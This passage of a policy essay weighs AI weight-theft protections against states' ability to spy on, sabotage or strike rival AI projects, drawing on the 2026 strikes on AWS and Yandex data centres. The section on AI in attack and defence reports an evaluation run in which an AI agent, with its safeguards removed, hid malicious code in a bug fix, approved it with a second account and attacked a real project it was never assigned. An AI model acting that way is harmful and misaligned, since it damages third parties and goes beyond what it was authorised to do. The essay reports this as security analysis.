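The company gave a fuller account in August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the 186-page document, lists ten controls on access to the weights. The bandwidth limit, two-person approval and approved programs are still there. The others are:

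- physical security keys for logging in
- authorisation of each device
- restrictions on where in the cloud the company stores files
- a fresh login every hour for the most powerful accounts
- separation of the network into segments
- central monitoring for unusual activity
- refusal of sensitive operations from unapproved locations

Under the test, all ten measures guard against model theft without shielding a site from attack. Outsiders will find them hard to judge because Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of them without revealing which six.

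Anthropic's stated aim is to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It excludes sophisticated insiders and governments that attack with chains of previously unknown software flaws. It says no leading developer, itself included, can currently withstand such attackers, which would include OpenAI and Google. *Closing the AI Security Gap* agrees, putting the leading companies at about SL3. OpenAI's head of security and a former head of security at Google DeepMind contributed to the SL5 draft, but Thiergart and colleagues note that contributors don't necessarily endorse it.

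Anthropic also expects weight theft to become more tempting as its stricter customer checks and other defences make alternatives such as distillation more expensive. In distillation, someone collects thousands of a model's answers and trains another model on them, which can reproduce much of the original's ability without its weights.

Anthropic's plans have moved towards isolation. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October, Anthropic (2026) reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it had built prototypes of air-gapped environments to measure how much they reduce productivity, and that it planned to run models in isolated environments soon. It had also built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights, mainly to catch tampering. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists a study of confidential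 computing across all of model development as a candidate project in February, but the company chose two other projects.

Anthropic put most of its work on the air-gap prototypes into computing controls and set the matching physical controls aside. A supporter of MAIM would agree with those priorities, but supporting MAIM was not Anthropic's motive. In the same update, it added goals for the physical security of data centres because it was building more of its own.

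Anthropic recommends stronger defences than it now has. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that the company's 2026 policy recommends RAND's SL4 for the industry, with protection against insiders, including the chief executive.

### The NIST draft

US government guidance for AI data centres is at an early stage. NIST published Guo and Tomlinson's draft, SP 800-239, on 27 July 2026 and took comments until 25 September. The draft responds to the government's AI Action Plan, which called for new technical standards. It analyses threats and makes basic recommendations, and NIST intends to base guidelines on these later.

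Guo and Tomlinson cover only the computing environment, meaning access, management, computation and storage. They leave the building, its perimeter, the power and cooling controls, the staff and the supply chain to separate work. Their recommendations overlap with much of the SL5 draft but are less demanding. Guo and Tomlinson favour confidential computing, chips with a root of trust, continuous checks on every user and device, and human approval for critical actions. They mention limits on data flowing in and out as an option for some high-security sites, whereas Thiergart and colleagues require a limit on everything leaving a weight enclave.

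Because of this narrow scope, most of the draft's security advice is theft-only, but its advice on fault tolerance can help training recover from a strike. Guo and Tomlinson recommend spare hardware and frequent checkpoints, which are saved copies of a half-trained model, because chips in a large data centre fail every day and a single failure can halt weeks of training. A strike on the building can destroy any checkpoints stored there, but if the owner stores them at another site, training can resume from the last one as soon as chips are available. Off-site checkpoints are therefore strike-only in effect, like backup generators.

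### AI in attack and defence

RAND tied each security level to a class of attacker, and AI is changing what each class can do. Guo and Tomlinson warn that AI lowers the barrier to entry for attackers and speeds up attacks on previously unknown flaws. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In ten runs, models acted on their own against real targets on the internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took most of these actions. The institute had deliberately given it internet access and removed its normal safeguards. In the most serious case that *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project by hiding it in a genuine bug fix, and used a second account to approve the change. The agent had picked the wrong target, and nobody had told it to attack a real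 project.

If criminals can rent skills that only intelligence agencies used to have, SL3 may no longer keep out the thieves it was designed to stop. A developer that wants only to keep its weights from terrorists might then need SL4. Physical limits on a network should also become more valuable as attacks on software become easier, because a more skilled intruder finds more software flaws but can't push data through a hardware limit any faster.

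AI can also help the defence. By January 2027 Anthropic wants central records of all its critical AI development, and wants to use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by human or AI insiders. In February 2026 it also listed, as a candidate project, an assessment of AI tools that find software flaws, patch them automatically and detect unusual activity. Tools that find and patch flaws should suit a weight enclave particularly well, because it runs only a small amount of approved software. They don't protect against a backdoor in the chip or a bribed custodian.

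## What theft protection does to covert and cyber sabotage

Encryption, air gaps and staff vetting make a data centre harder to spy on or sabotage, but they don't protect it from missiles. A saboteur who wants to spoil a training run quietly needs a way into the network, a helper on the staff or a chance to tamper with supplies. A thief needs much the same things, so measures that stop thieves also stop many saboteurs. This is a problem for MAIM, because its supporters want rivals to have mild ways to object before they consider missiles.

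### Which steps each measure closes

The table covers the first four steps of the escalation ladder. It has no column for weight theft because most of these measures are meant to prevent it. "Blocked" means the usual methods stop working, and "hindered" means they become harder or less reliable. The ratings are rough judgements of each measure on its own, implemented at about the strength the SL5 draft calls for.

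| Measure | Espionage | Covert sabotage | Open cyberattack | Strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption of stored and moving weights | Hindered | Hindered | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Confidential computing | Hindered | Hindered | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Air gap | Hindered | Hindered | Blocked | Unaffected |
| Approved software only | Hindered | Hindered | Hindered | Unaffected |
| Limit on outgoing data | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
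| Vetting and monitoring of staff | Hindered | Hindered | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Two-person approval | Unaffected | Hindered | Hindered | Unaffected |
| Screening of incoming data | Unaffected | Hindered | Hindered | Unaffected |
| Checks on supplied hardware | Hindered | Hindered | Hindered | Unaffected |
| All of these together, if they work as intended | Hindered | Blocked | Blocked | Unaffected |

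An air gap blocks remote attacks on the AI network, but the controls for power and cooling may be on other networks. Confidential computing can stop a hostile host from reading the weights, but the host can still shut down the chips. Even the full set of measures only hinders espionage, because a building's size, power use and deliveries remain visible from outside.

The limit on outgoing data is the only measure that doesn't affect any of the four steps. Stealing a model means sending out terabytes of data, whereas a spy's report is only a few pages and sabotage mostly involves incoming data. A cap on outgoing volume therefore blocks little besides theft, which makes it the best digital measure for someone who wants to secure the weights but leave projects open to attack. It can't work alone, since a thief might still carry a disk out of the building.

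Screening incoming data gives some protection against theft, because a malicious input might trick a model into leaking secrets. But much of its value is in preventing sabotage, by keeping out material that would corrupt a model or spoil research. Thiergart and colleagues include it because they want to protect integrity as well as secrecy.

A few theft protections make disruption slightly easier. For example, some encryption devices cut the connection when they fail, so that no data passes unprotected. The SL5 draft leaves open how to provide spares for them, and until a developer solves that problem, a single device failure can cut the link between buildings.

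### If only strikes remain

Cyberattacks between rival states are already common, but a missile strike on another power's civilian AI project would be far outside accepted conduct, as Delaney notes in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate over MAIM. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) One reader who commented on the review estimated a 95% chance that China would use the milder forms of sabotage against a threatening American project, but only about a 20% chance that it would strike directly. These are one person's guesses, but the gap between them is plausible. If theft protection removes the milder options, a rival can only threaten direct strikes, which it is much less likely to carry out and which would do far more damage.

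Delaney points out that China doesn't seem able to hit the United States with long-range missiles that Americans would know were not nuclear, which adds to the danger. Covert and cyber sabotage carry some of the same risk. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US nuclear policy review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

Mild interference also alerts a government that has misjudged its rival's limits. *Against racing to AGI* warns that MAIM works only if the key people already believe in it, and that there may always be someone who has missed the message. If security measures block covert and cyber sabotage, that person might first learn of the danger from a strike.

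Losing the ability to monitor a rival's AI project may be worse than losing the ability to disrupt it. Hendrycks and Khoja expect poor visibility to push states towards early or mistaken escalation. They think a state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

A spy inside an AI project can make a strike on it less likely. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that a closed project is running an intelligence recursion, and is willing to strike if the chance is above 20%. If it can't see inside, it strikes, with a 70% chance of hitting a harmless project. Now suppose it has a spy whose reports are right 90% of the time. A report of danger raises its estimate to 79%, and a reassuring report lowers it to 4.5%, so it strikes only after a report of danger. The chance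 of a strike falls from 100% to 34%, and the chance of a strike on a harmless project falls from 70% to 7%. However, there is now a 3% chance that the government leaves a dangerous project alone.

The result changes if the government is less suspicious. If its initial estimate is 10%, it never strikes without information, but with the spy it strikes 18% of the time, and half of those strikes are mistakes. Secrecy can therefore keep the peace with a trusting rival, but only because that rival no longer deters anything. Between governments that already suspect each other, the case MAIM is meant for, secrecy is more likely to cause a strike.

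According to the comment beneath Delaney's review, if defences against cyberattack became too good, China would probably be reluctant to escalate and would speed up its own project instead. In that case, theft protection would end the deterrence regime by leading to a race, without any missile strikes.

### How much security different strategists want

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want security good enough to keep weights from terrorists and from insiders with ideological motives. They say that security against a superpower is implausible, and that the drastic steps it would need would raise the risk of escalation. If such security is implausible, the warning about escalation matters less, because a rival superpower will get in anyway. The warning matters most if developers might keep a rival out, or if the rival believes that they might.

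Hendrycks and Khoja support the first claim by pointing out that security at most AI companies is lax and that fixing it would take time and make a company less competitive. That is a good reason to think security that can withstand a superpower won't arrive soon, but it doesn't show that it never will. The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to switch on SL5 within six months of deciding to. The comment on Delaney's review suggests that AI agents may eventually prove a developer's whole codebase secure and replace the staff whom spies would otherwise recruit.

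Barnett and Scher (2025) argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that a regime based on threats of sabotage largely depends on security strong enough to stop models from spreading to non-state actors but weak enough for states to see and sabotage each other's projects. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours an international halt to dangerous AI development. They leave open whether real projects will have that level of security.

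Barnett and Scher think the stability of such a regime depends on how well states can see each other's progress, how well they can sabotage it, and how long a state would need to develop dangerous capabilities in secret (the breakout time). Theft protection makes progress harder to see and to sabotage. The regime could still be stable if states compensated by lengthening the breakout time, for example by dismantling some data centres. Barnett and Scher still don't recommend it. They rate its risk of war as high, though its risk of misuse by terrorists and criminals as low.

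They also ask whether sabotage can work repeatedly, since each attack shows the victim a weakness that it will probably fix. A government could run out of methods this way, and its rival's security would rise even if nobody had planned to reach SL5. A promise not to pursue SL5 would therefore be hard to keep after the first few attacks.

Delaney's review advises people who prefer MAIM to an American race not to pursue SL5, because weaker security gives rivals more visibility and makes cyberattacks more effective, so a confrontation is less likely to reach missiles. It advises people who prefer the race to do the reverse, hardening data centres and spreading out training. Delaney puts the chance that MAIM would delay American AI by at least six months at only about 25%, so a government that gave up SL5 to support MAIM would weaken its security for a benefit that may not come.

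Nevo's national programme, which is meant to stop sabotage as well as theft, would take two to three years, with the White House coordinating the military, intelligence and research agencies. It has five parts:

- **Software:** government security agencies would refine methods of auditing code and pass them on to AI companies, and researchers would develop tools to rewrite software or verify it mathematically.
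- **Hardware:** agencies would share tamper-protection technology with chipmakers and map the supply chain.
- **Staff:** the government would help companies screen and protect people with sensitive access.
- **Buildings:** after a feasibility study and small prototypes that run models but don't train large ones, the government would own full-scale secure data centres costing tens of billions of dollars.
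- **Operations:** intelligence agencies would attack important AI systems in quarterly exercises, sometimes with an insider's credentials, and require quick repairs.

The quarterly exercises would be especially hard for a MAIM supporter to accept, because they would find and close the openings that a rival's saboteurs rely on. The programme also considers a national reserve of critical AI components, modelled on America's oil reserve. The reserve has little to do with theft, but it would shorten repairs after a strike.

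Nevo's best argument for blocking covert sabotage is that a rival with enough access to slow a dangerous project may also have enough to corrupt a model that hospitals, power companies or the armed forces use. A foreign state might, for example, plant a hidden backdoor in an AI system and save it for a war. MAIM's supporters want rivals to be able to slow dangerous projects, but no developer can leave an opening for that without also exposing its models to corruption.

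Nevo stresses that the government would be building an option that it need not use immediately. That should worry a rival less than finished fortifications would. But if a developer can put SL5 in place within six months, a rival that depends on covert access has six months to use that access before losing it. An announcement that a company was moving to SL5 could therefore prompt the sabotage that SL5 was meant to prevent.

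Most of the security field is closer to Nevo's position than to MAIM. Gekker and colleagues ranked priorities for AI security, drawing on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets ranked first in importance, confidential computing fourth and the secure weight module eighth.

### Stopping at a middle level

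A developer could try to meet Barnett and Scher's condition by choosing an intermediate level such as SL4, which should stop terrorists and most standard operations by leading cyber powers but not their top-priority ones. An attempt to stop an intelligence recursion would surely be a top priority, so SL4 would leave a route open for serious sabotage. But it would also obstruct the routine spying that tells a government whether a recursion is under way, taking away much of the information needed to use that route well.

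SL3 would leave more room for spying, but a developer can't leave a weakness that only one government is able to use. An American company that stayed at SL3 so that China could watch it would also be open to Russia, North Korea and any other country with a capable intelligence service.

AI makes any middle level of security hard to maintain, because such a level depends on states being more skilled than everyone else. Suppose ten criminal or terrorist groups try to steal a model each year, and each has a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. If AI tools raise each group's chance to 5%, the total rises to about 40%. The developer can strengthen its defences until each group's chance is back at 1%, but this will usually hinder the rival state too. Nevo expects AI to strengthen less well-resourced attackers in particular, so the developer would have to keep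 strengthening its defences, which would soon exceed the middle level.

States will probably keep an advantage in things that AI can't easily do, such as recruiting employees and influencing suppliers. A developer could be strict about remote hacking and more relaxed about staff and supply chains, leaving an opening that few criminals could use. But ideological insiders could use it, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang specifically want to keep them out.

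A better version would strictly limit what leaves the network but only moderately restrict who gets in. A hard limit on outgoing data slows bulk theft however skilled the thief is, and two-person control over disks would make it harder to carry the weights out by hand. Intruders could still read research notes, spoil work or hold the developer to ransom, which is a serious drawback. But the weights would be reasonably safe, and a rival could still look inside the network.

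### Strict secrecy with exposed power and cooling

Alternatively, a developer could protect the weights as strictly as it liked and give the site's power and cooling only ordinary commercial security. A rival could then still disrupt the project to some extent without missiles, but shutting the site down would not help an attacker steal the weights.

In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues list the isolation of shared power, cooling and fire suppression between protected areas as an open question. If the utility controls had any connection to the AI network, thieves could exploit a weakness in them to get into the network, so the developer would have to keep the two completely separate.

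Criminals, terrorists and other states could all use this opening, with help from AI. But they could cause only a temporary outage, so this arrangement should survive AI-assisted attackers better than a middle security level would. Its weakness is that a company will want better protection and backup power if extortionists shut down its data centre every few months, and a government would find it hard to explain why the company shouldn't have them.

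The cause of an outage would also be unclear. Even if MAIM can deter a project's owner without proof of who carried out an attack, the owner's government could still blame the rival for a criminal's attack and retaliate. Delaney suggests putting data centres in remote places, away from critical civilian and military infrastructure, which would at least reduce the loss of life and the pressure to respond.

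Exposed utilities don't help a rival see what a project is doing. The rival could interrupt the project but would have little idea when it needed to, so leaving utilities exposed makes sense only if the rival has a separate way to monitor the project.

### Agreed inspection and joint off-switches

States could replace covert access with access both sides agree to. Barnett and Scher mention the Treaty on Open Skies, which let governments fly reconnaissance aircraft over each other's territory. For AI, agreed inspection could range from counting chips to checking what a data centre is running. Unlike a security weakness, inspection gives access to a named party on known terms. Inspectors may still be spies, and attackers might get in through monitoring equipment, but a developer can defend one known device more easily than a network left deliberately weak.

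Inspection may not need to reveal everything about a state's AI projects to reassure a rival. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes assurances that such projects won't threaten other states' sovereignty, in particular by undermining their nuclear deterrents. A rival that trusted such an assurance would have less reason to assume the worst about what inspection didn't reveal.

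Seeing inside a site doesn't let a rival stop the work there, though. Barnett and Scher ask what would be an acceptable and workable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers". One candidate is a joint off-switch built into the chips.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across each AI chip. Each block disables circuitry that the chip needs unless the chip has a valid licence. To renew the licence, the chip sends out fresh random numbers and waits for a reply signed with the right secret key. If no reply comes, the chip stops. Using so many blocks is meant to make the switch hard to remove, because an owner would have to defeat many of them to get the chip working properly again.

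Air-gapped sites may object to sending anything out, but the amount of data is small. The random numbers take up about 10 kilobytes. If each of 100,000 chips sent that much, the total would be 1 gigabyte, which would take about 2.2 hours to send at 1 megabit per second. A 2-terabyte model is 2,000 times larger. The site would also have to let the signed replies in, so its air gap would no longer be complete.

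Who controls a chip's off-switch matters more than how the hardware works. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the main objection to off-switches is political, because many states would refuse to give one authority the power to disable their chips. It mentions proposals that would require several countries to agree before anyone could switch chips off, though nobody has designed such a system in detail. That rule would suit a shared regulator, but it would be useless for MAIM if the project's own government had a vote, because that government could veto the shutdown. MAIM would instead need a rule that both governments must sign for the chips to keep running. Either government could then stop the other's project alone, and each would know that the other could do the same in return.

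The same rule would let a government switch off its rival's AI during a trade dispute. The temptation would grow as the rival's economy came to rely on those chips, so the switch would have to be limited to the most dangerous projects. A hacker who disrupted the signing system could halt both countries' projects, and a developer that stole the other government's key could sign its own licences and carry on unnoticed. Neither attack would expose any weights. A signing system is small enough to defend well, so an off-switch should hold up better against AI-assisted outsiders than a middle security level would. The chips' owner is harder to defend against because it keeps the chips in its own building for years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that it may be difficult to design an emergency shutdown mechanism that can resist adversaries.

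The same work describes a much simpler way to shut down a data centre, in which the operator disconnects it from its main and backup power. Outsiders could probably confirm the shutdown from the site's power use or heat. This method depends on the operator's cooperation, so it can't replace sabotage as a threat. But it would give a government a specific demand to make before it attacked, and a way to check whether its rival had complied. It would work best at sites used only for AI, because disconnecting a shared data centre would also cut off unrelated customers.

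Hendrycks and Khoja expect verification to supplement espionage and sabotage eventually, but they doubt that states will hurry to adopt it without the pressure of deterrence. The SL5 Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029, while chips with off-switches would take years to design and manufacture, and longer to replace the chips already in use. If developers close their networks before governments have agreed on inspections, rivals will for a time be unable to see the most dangerous projects or interfere with them quietly.

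## Burial, blast walls, air defence and dispersal

If theft protection blocks spying and cyberattack, a rival that wants to stop an AI project has few options besides a physical strike. Four measures serve mainly to make a strike fail: putting the machines underground, building walls that absorb blast, shooting down incoming weapons, and spreading the work over several sites. MAIM's supporters would want to limit all four, so they need to know how well each one works and whether an owner could honestly claim that it keeps thieves out.

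The effects of strikes on ordinary, unprotected data centres were mostly guesswork until 2026, when two wars provided some evidence.

### The strikes of 2026

In early March, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Another drone came down close to an AWS building in Bahrain and damaged the site. AWS reported structural damage, interrupted power and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*).

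AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centres set far enough apart that a fire or power cut in one shouldn't affect the others. In April a second Bahrain zone failed, and the whole region went offline. On 15 September AWS said it could not recover data that customers had kept only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the three UAE zones. It said the damage in Bahrain went beyond what its spare systems could withstand, and promised to give its next update on the region in early 2027.

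AWS said most customers had already restarted in other regions, from backups or by copying data they could still reach (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). The strikes removed computing capacity for more than six months, but most customers could carry on because AWS had room elsewhere. A leading AI project might not find room so easily, since it may need most of its owner's largest site. The head of one AWS partner company told Haranas that people don't realise how scarce computing capacity is.

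In October, Ukraine attacked Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres. Drones hit three of Yandex's six data centres in four days, according to Antoniuk's *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (2026). Two shut down completely and the third lost part of its equipment. The three had a combined capacity of about 115 megawatts. Experts cited in Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) thought restoring the damaged infrastructure could take months or years.

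The three sites also housed the supercomputers Yandex uses to train its AI models. Specialists quoted in Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026) thought fire and soot had probably damaged all three machines badly, and that replacing their Nvidia chips could take years. On 26 October Yandex said that all three were undamaged and that it was installing them at new sites, according to Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026).

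Yandex has an incentive to sound reassuring, but if its statement is accurate, the attack closed the buildings and left the AI chips usable, so training would be delayed by weeks or months instead of years. The owner of a gigawatt campus could not easily recover as quickly, because it would have to find power and cooling elsewhere for nearly nine times the capacity of all three Yandex sites combined.

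Most of Yandex's stored data survived too. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) reported that the company's engineers had restored access to 97.16% of cloud customers' data by 10 November. The company gave up on the rest because the equipment was too badly damaged and those customers had no backups on its platform.

Both campaigns support MAIM's claim that ordinary data centres are easy to disable, but they provide much less evidence about a site whose owner has prepared for attack.

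### Burial

Earth and rock absorb blast, so an attacker needs a weapon that can penetrate them or can hit only what remains on the surface. Jones (2025), in *Corporations dig deeper*, describes bunkers that the American firm Survival Condo models on Cold War missile silos, 200 feet down with concrete walls nine feet thick. A physicist told Jones that a missile landing within about 1,000 feet would damage such a bunker, but one landing farther away would probably leave it intact. The original silos had to withstand nuclear attack, so a conventional weapon would presumably have to land much closer to damage one.

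Burying the chips may do more to shorten an outage than to prevent one, because they would still depend on cooling equipment at the surface. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a buried 1-gigawatt hall has to move about a gigawatt of heat to the surface. A strike on the surface equipment could still stop the work, but the chips would survive, and the owner could probably replace cooling equipment sooner than a building full of scarce accelerators.

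The most concrete cost figures come from Larry Hall, who owns Survival Condo. He told Jones (2026), in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*, that an underground data centre in the United States costs more than $2,000 per square foot, about twice as much as a new one above ground. An underground shelter the size of an average data centre might cost $200 million before power, cooling and servers. Hall estimated that building it would take over three years, compared with one and a half to three years on the surface.

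MAIM is much more pessimistic and estimates that burial multiplies the normal building time by three to five. That would extend Hall's surface schedule to between four and a half and 15 years.

Both sides have a stake in the answer, since Hall sells bunkers and MAIM works better if burial is impractical. In 2025, the builders who spoke to Jones could not point to a completed project. The two sides may also have different buildings in mind, since most of Hall's clients want something smaller than an average data centre and a frontier AI campus is many times larger than one. The cavern in DatacenterDynamics' *The unexpected benefits of going underground* costs €500 per cubic metre and suits a data centre of about 2 megawatts, so a 1-gigawatt project would need about 500 of them. A company in *Renaissance unveils subterranean data centre design* (Salivio, 2026) says its design could fit 1,000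 megawatts under 30 acres, but it hopes to sign its first deals only in 2027. Both estimates of how long burial would take will remain guesses until someone builds at that scale.

Cost is probably not the main obstacle to burying a site. If a 1-gigawatt site needs 3 million square feet of building and burial adds $1,000 per square foot, the extra cost is $3 billion. That is about a tenth of the $30 billion budget for the 1-gigawatt first phase of the UAE's planned AI campus.

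Wildeford and Delaney think a sufficiently motivated military AI project could use underground data centres that are hard to strike or hack, and that concealed ones might let a state develop advanced AI in relative secrecy. They also describe a deliberate alternative to MAIM in which the United States would harden its sites, threaten massive retaliation for any attack and make its progress hard to judge. A commenter on their essay accepts that hardened sites could weaken mutual vulnerability, but suggests that states that value the stability it provides could agree not to build them.

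The cost figures support Wildeford and Delaney. A government that thinks superintelligence will decide its future won't be deterred by paying double for a building. It can also keep using its surface sites while it digs, so a long construction period delays the protection more than it delays the AI.

The long construction period is still useful to MAIM's supporters, because it gives a rival years to notice the work and object. Like an announced move to SL5, it is also dangerous, because the rival may act while it still can. Unfinished sites can be targets. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that, within days of the Yandex attacks, Ukraine hit a Sberbank data centre that was still under construction.

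Burial helps slightly against theft. John Bekisz, a security consultant, told Jones in 2025 that an underground site is more isolated and has controlled entrances. But a surface building can also have few doors and good guards, and burial doesn't protect against hackers. If a site already controls its entrances and shields its rooms, burying it leaves the chance of theft roughly unchanged, so burial is a strike-only measure.

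### Blast walls

Blast walls work best against near misses like the one in Bahrain. Thick reinforced concrete can shield the machines from pressure and flying debris when a weapon lands nearby, but it is much less reliable against a direct hit. Suppose a weapon has a 50% chance of disabling a hall by hitting it and a 30% chance of disabling it from close by. If walls remove the second risk, the number of weapons an attacker needs rises from two to five, using the formula from the worked example. Walls would hinder an attacker with very accurate weapons less, because few of those weapons would miss.

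Walls inside the building may be just as valuable. Some of the damage at AWS came from water used to fight fires, and specialists initially thought smoke had ruined Yandex's supercomputers. Dividing a large hall into sealed compartments can stop one fire from damaging all the machines, which shortens repairs. Many owners would want some compartments anyway in case of accidental fires.

Blast-resistant walls should cost less than burial because they need extra concrete but no excavation, and including them in the original design should add little time. Adding them to existing buildings is harder. Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, told Jones in 2026 that adding security measures to existing data centres would take significant time and effort.

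According to Bekisz, commercial data centres already defend against car bombs and smuggled explosives with blast-proof windows, vehicle barriers and doors that resist forced entry. The doors and barriers also keep out thieves. Blast walls add protection only against strikes, because an ordinary solid wall already keeps intruders away from the servers.

### Air defence

Air defence stops weapons before they arrive. Sensors detect and track the incoming weapon, and a crew then fires an interceptor at it or jams the signals it uses to navigate. Jamming does little against a missile that steers by internal instruments, so a site that expects missiles needs interceptors as well.

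An air defence battery can run out of interceptors. If it has 16 and fires two at each incoming weapon, it can engage eight weapons before the crew has to reload, and any that arrive during the reload are unopposed. The multiplier in the worked example assumed that the defence never ran out, so it overstates what a small battery adds against a large attack. Cheap drones make the problem worse, because the defender may spend more on each interceptor than the attacker spent on the drone.

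The cost of air defence depends largely on whether the site is already inside a defended area. The analyst Jesse Marks, as summarised by Jones in 2026, points out that Gulf states have long defended oil refineries and desalination plants against missiles. Marks asks whether they will extend the same cover to data centres or treat them as ordinary commercial property. Extending existing cover should be much quicker than burying a data centre. But the places with the best cover are often targets themselves. The first phase of the UAE campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has been repeatedly targeted by Iran.

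A company can't normally buy missile batteries, so air defence also needs a government. Antoniuk reported that, after the October strikes, Russia's digital development minister said the ministry was working with the Defence Ministry on how to protect Yandex's sites. A government can move launchers to a site within days or weeks, so a rival can't be sure that an exposed site will stay exposed.

Air defence against missiles has no effect on theft, so it is the clearest strike-only measure of the four. The sixth step of the test complicates this, because a battery that protects a city or an air base also protects any data centre nearby, and the government would want it there even without the data centre. Asking a state to leave a remote AI campus undefended is a limited request, but asking it to withdraw a capital city's defences because of a data centre in the suburbs would be hopeless.

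### Dispersal

An owner who wants to protect only data can do so cheaply by keeping copies in different regions. Kantarcioglu calls this the cheapest protection available, and the experience of AWS's customers supports that claim. But to keep computing after a strike, the owner needs working chips with spare capacity at other sites.

Yandex suffered widespread outages when it lost three of its six data centres. Suppose six equal sites each run at 80% of capacity. Together they do 4.8 sites' worth of work, so if three go down, the other three can carry at most 62.5% of it. To lose three sites without losing any work, the owner would have to run all six at no more than half capacity, which means buying at least twice as many chips as it normally uses. Antoniuk reports that Yandex advised cloud customers not to rely solely on switching between its own facilities, and that it arranged for competing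 cloud companies to host some of those customers.

The sites must also be far enough apart. flyingpenguin's *Datacenters Are America's National Security Blunder Vulnerable to Small Drones*, a post on a security blog, points out that availability zones are only tens of kilometres apart so that they can synchronise data quickly and cheaply. That distance is enough to protect against random failures, which rarely affect two zones at once, but not against an enemy that attacks several on purpose, as AWS found in Bahrain. Even Yandex's sites, in three Russian regions, were all within range of Ukrainian drones.

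The cost of dispersal comes from duplicate buildings, power connections and spare chips. Dispersal need not take much longer than building one campus, because an owner can build several sites at once, but suitable land with enough electricity is scarce.

Dispersal makes theft easier because every new site adds staff, equipment and communication links. In the earlier illustration, a foreign state had an 18% chance of finding a willing helper among 20 employees with access to the weights. With 20 such employees at each of five sites, the chance is 63%. A two-person rule helps, but if both recruits have to work at the same site, the chance still rises from 1.7% with one site to about 8% with five.

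Kantarcioglu also acknowledges that spreading data around raises the chance of a breach, but says strong encryption reduces the risk. This works for backups but less well for a model in use, because the chips at every site have to decrypt the weights. An owner that moved its model to rented machines in an emergency, as many AWS and Yandex customers did with their own workloads, might also have to accept much weaker security than it had before the strike.

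Under the test, dispersal is strike-only. It raises the number of weapons an attacker needs, but it also makes theft more likely, so someone who wants to keep weights safe and sites exposed has two reasons to oppose it.

### One building for each weight enclave

The draft SL5 standard allows a developer's isolated network to cover several locations, including offices and other data centres, over encrypted links. Its *Security Architecture Overview* requires every location to meet the full SL5 rules, so each extra site needs its own secure construction and cleared staff. A weight enclave can't span several locations, because the draft confines each one to a single building and limits the data it can send out.

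This rule makes it hard to spread one training run over several sites. During training, chips work on different batches of data and then combine their corrections to the weights. A full set of corrections is roughly as large as the model, so any link fast enough for training is also fast enough to steal the model. For a 2-terabyte model, exchanging one set per day would take a connection of about 185 megabits per second, and a thief who controlled that connection could send out the entire model in a day.

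Better compression would ease the conflict. If engineers could compress the corrections 100-fold, the daily exchange would need only 1.85 megabits per second. Stealing the whole model at that rate would take 100 days, or 25 if the thief compressed the weights to a quarter of their size.

The *Security Architecture Overview* suggests a slower alternative, which it calls speculative. The sites would train separately, and couriers would carry the day's corrections between them on disks. This could suit reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, because much of the work is running the model, which doesn't require constant updates.

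A developer can serve customers from several sites, because each site can hold a full copy of the model and answer requests independently. The text each site sends out is tiny compared with the weights. If a strike destroys one site, the others can take over its customers as far as their spare capacity allows. The developer has more copies to guard, but each can stay inside its own enclave, so the one-building rule doesn't prevent this dispersal.

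An intelligence recursion lies between the two, which is a problem for MAIM. Its many copies of a model could work in separate buildings. By the earlier figures, if 10,000 copies were split evenly over five sites, each site would need to send out only 1.6 megabits per second. The developer would still want one very large site to train the next model. A strike on that site would delay that model, but the research would continue at the other four. The one-building rule therefore keeps training runs concentrated, but it can't be relied on to keep the whole recursion in one place.

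### The redesign of the UAE campus

The UAE is considering all four measures. In 2025 it announced a 5-gigawatt, ten-square-mile AI campus in Abu Dhabi with American partners including OpenAI and Nvidia. Officials began to revise the plan after the March attacks, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times and based on six unnamed sources. The table separates the changes the sources expected from those officials were only considering in September.

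| Change | Status in September 2026 | Class under the test |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading the later phases over several sites | Likely | Strike-only; makes theft easier |
| Interceptors and jamming equipment | Part of the redesign, which was not final | Strike-only |
| Blast-resistant concrete | Likely, according to one source | Strike-only |
| Backup power and cooling | Likely, according to one source | Strike-only |
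| Some underground halls | Under consideration | Strike-only |
| Sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data | Under consideration | Strike-only |

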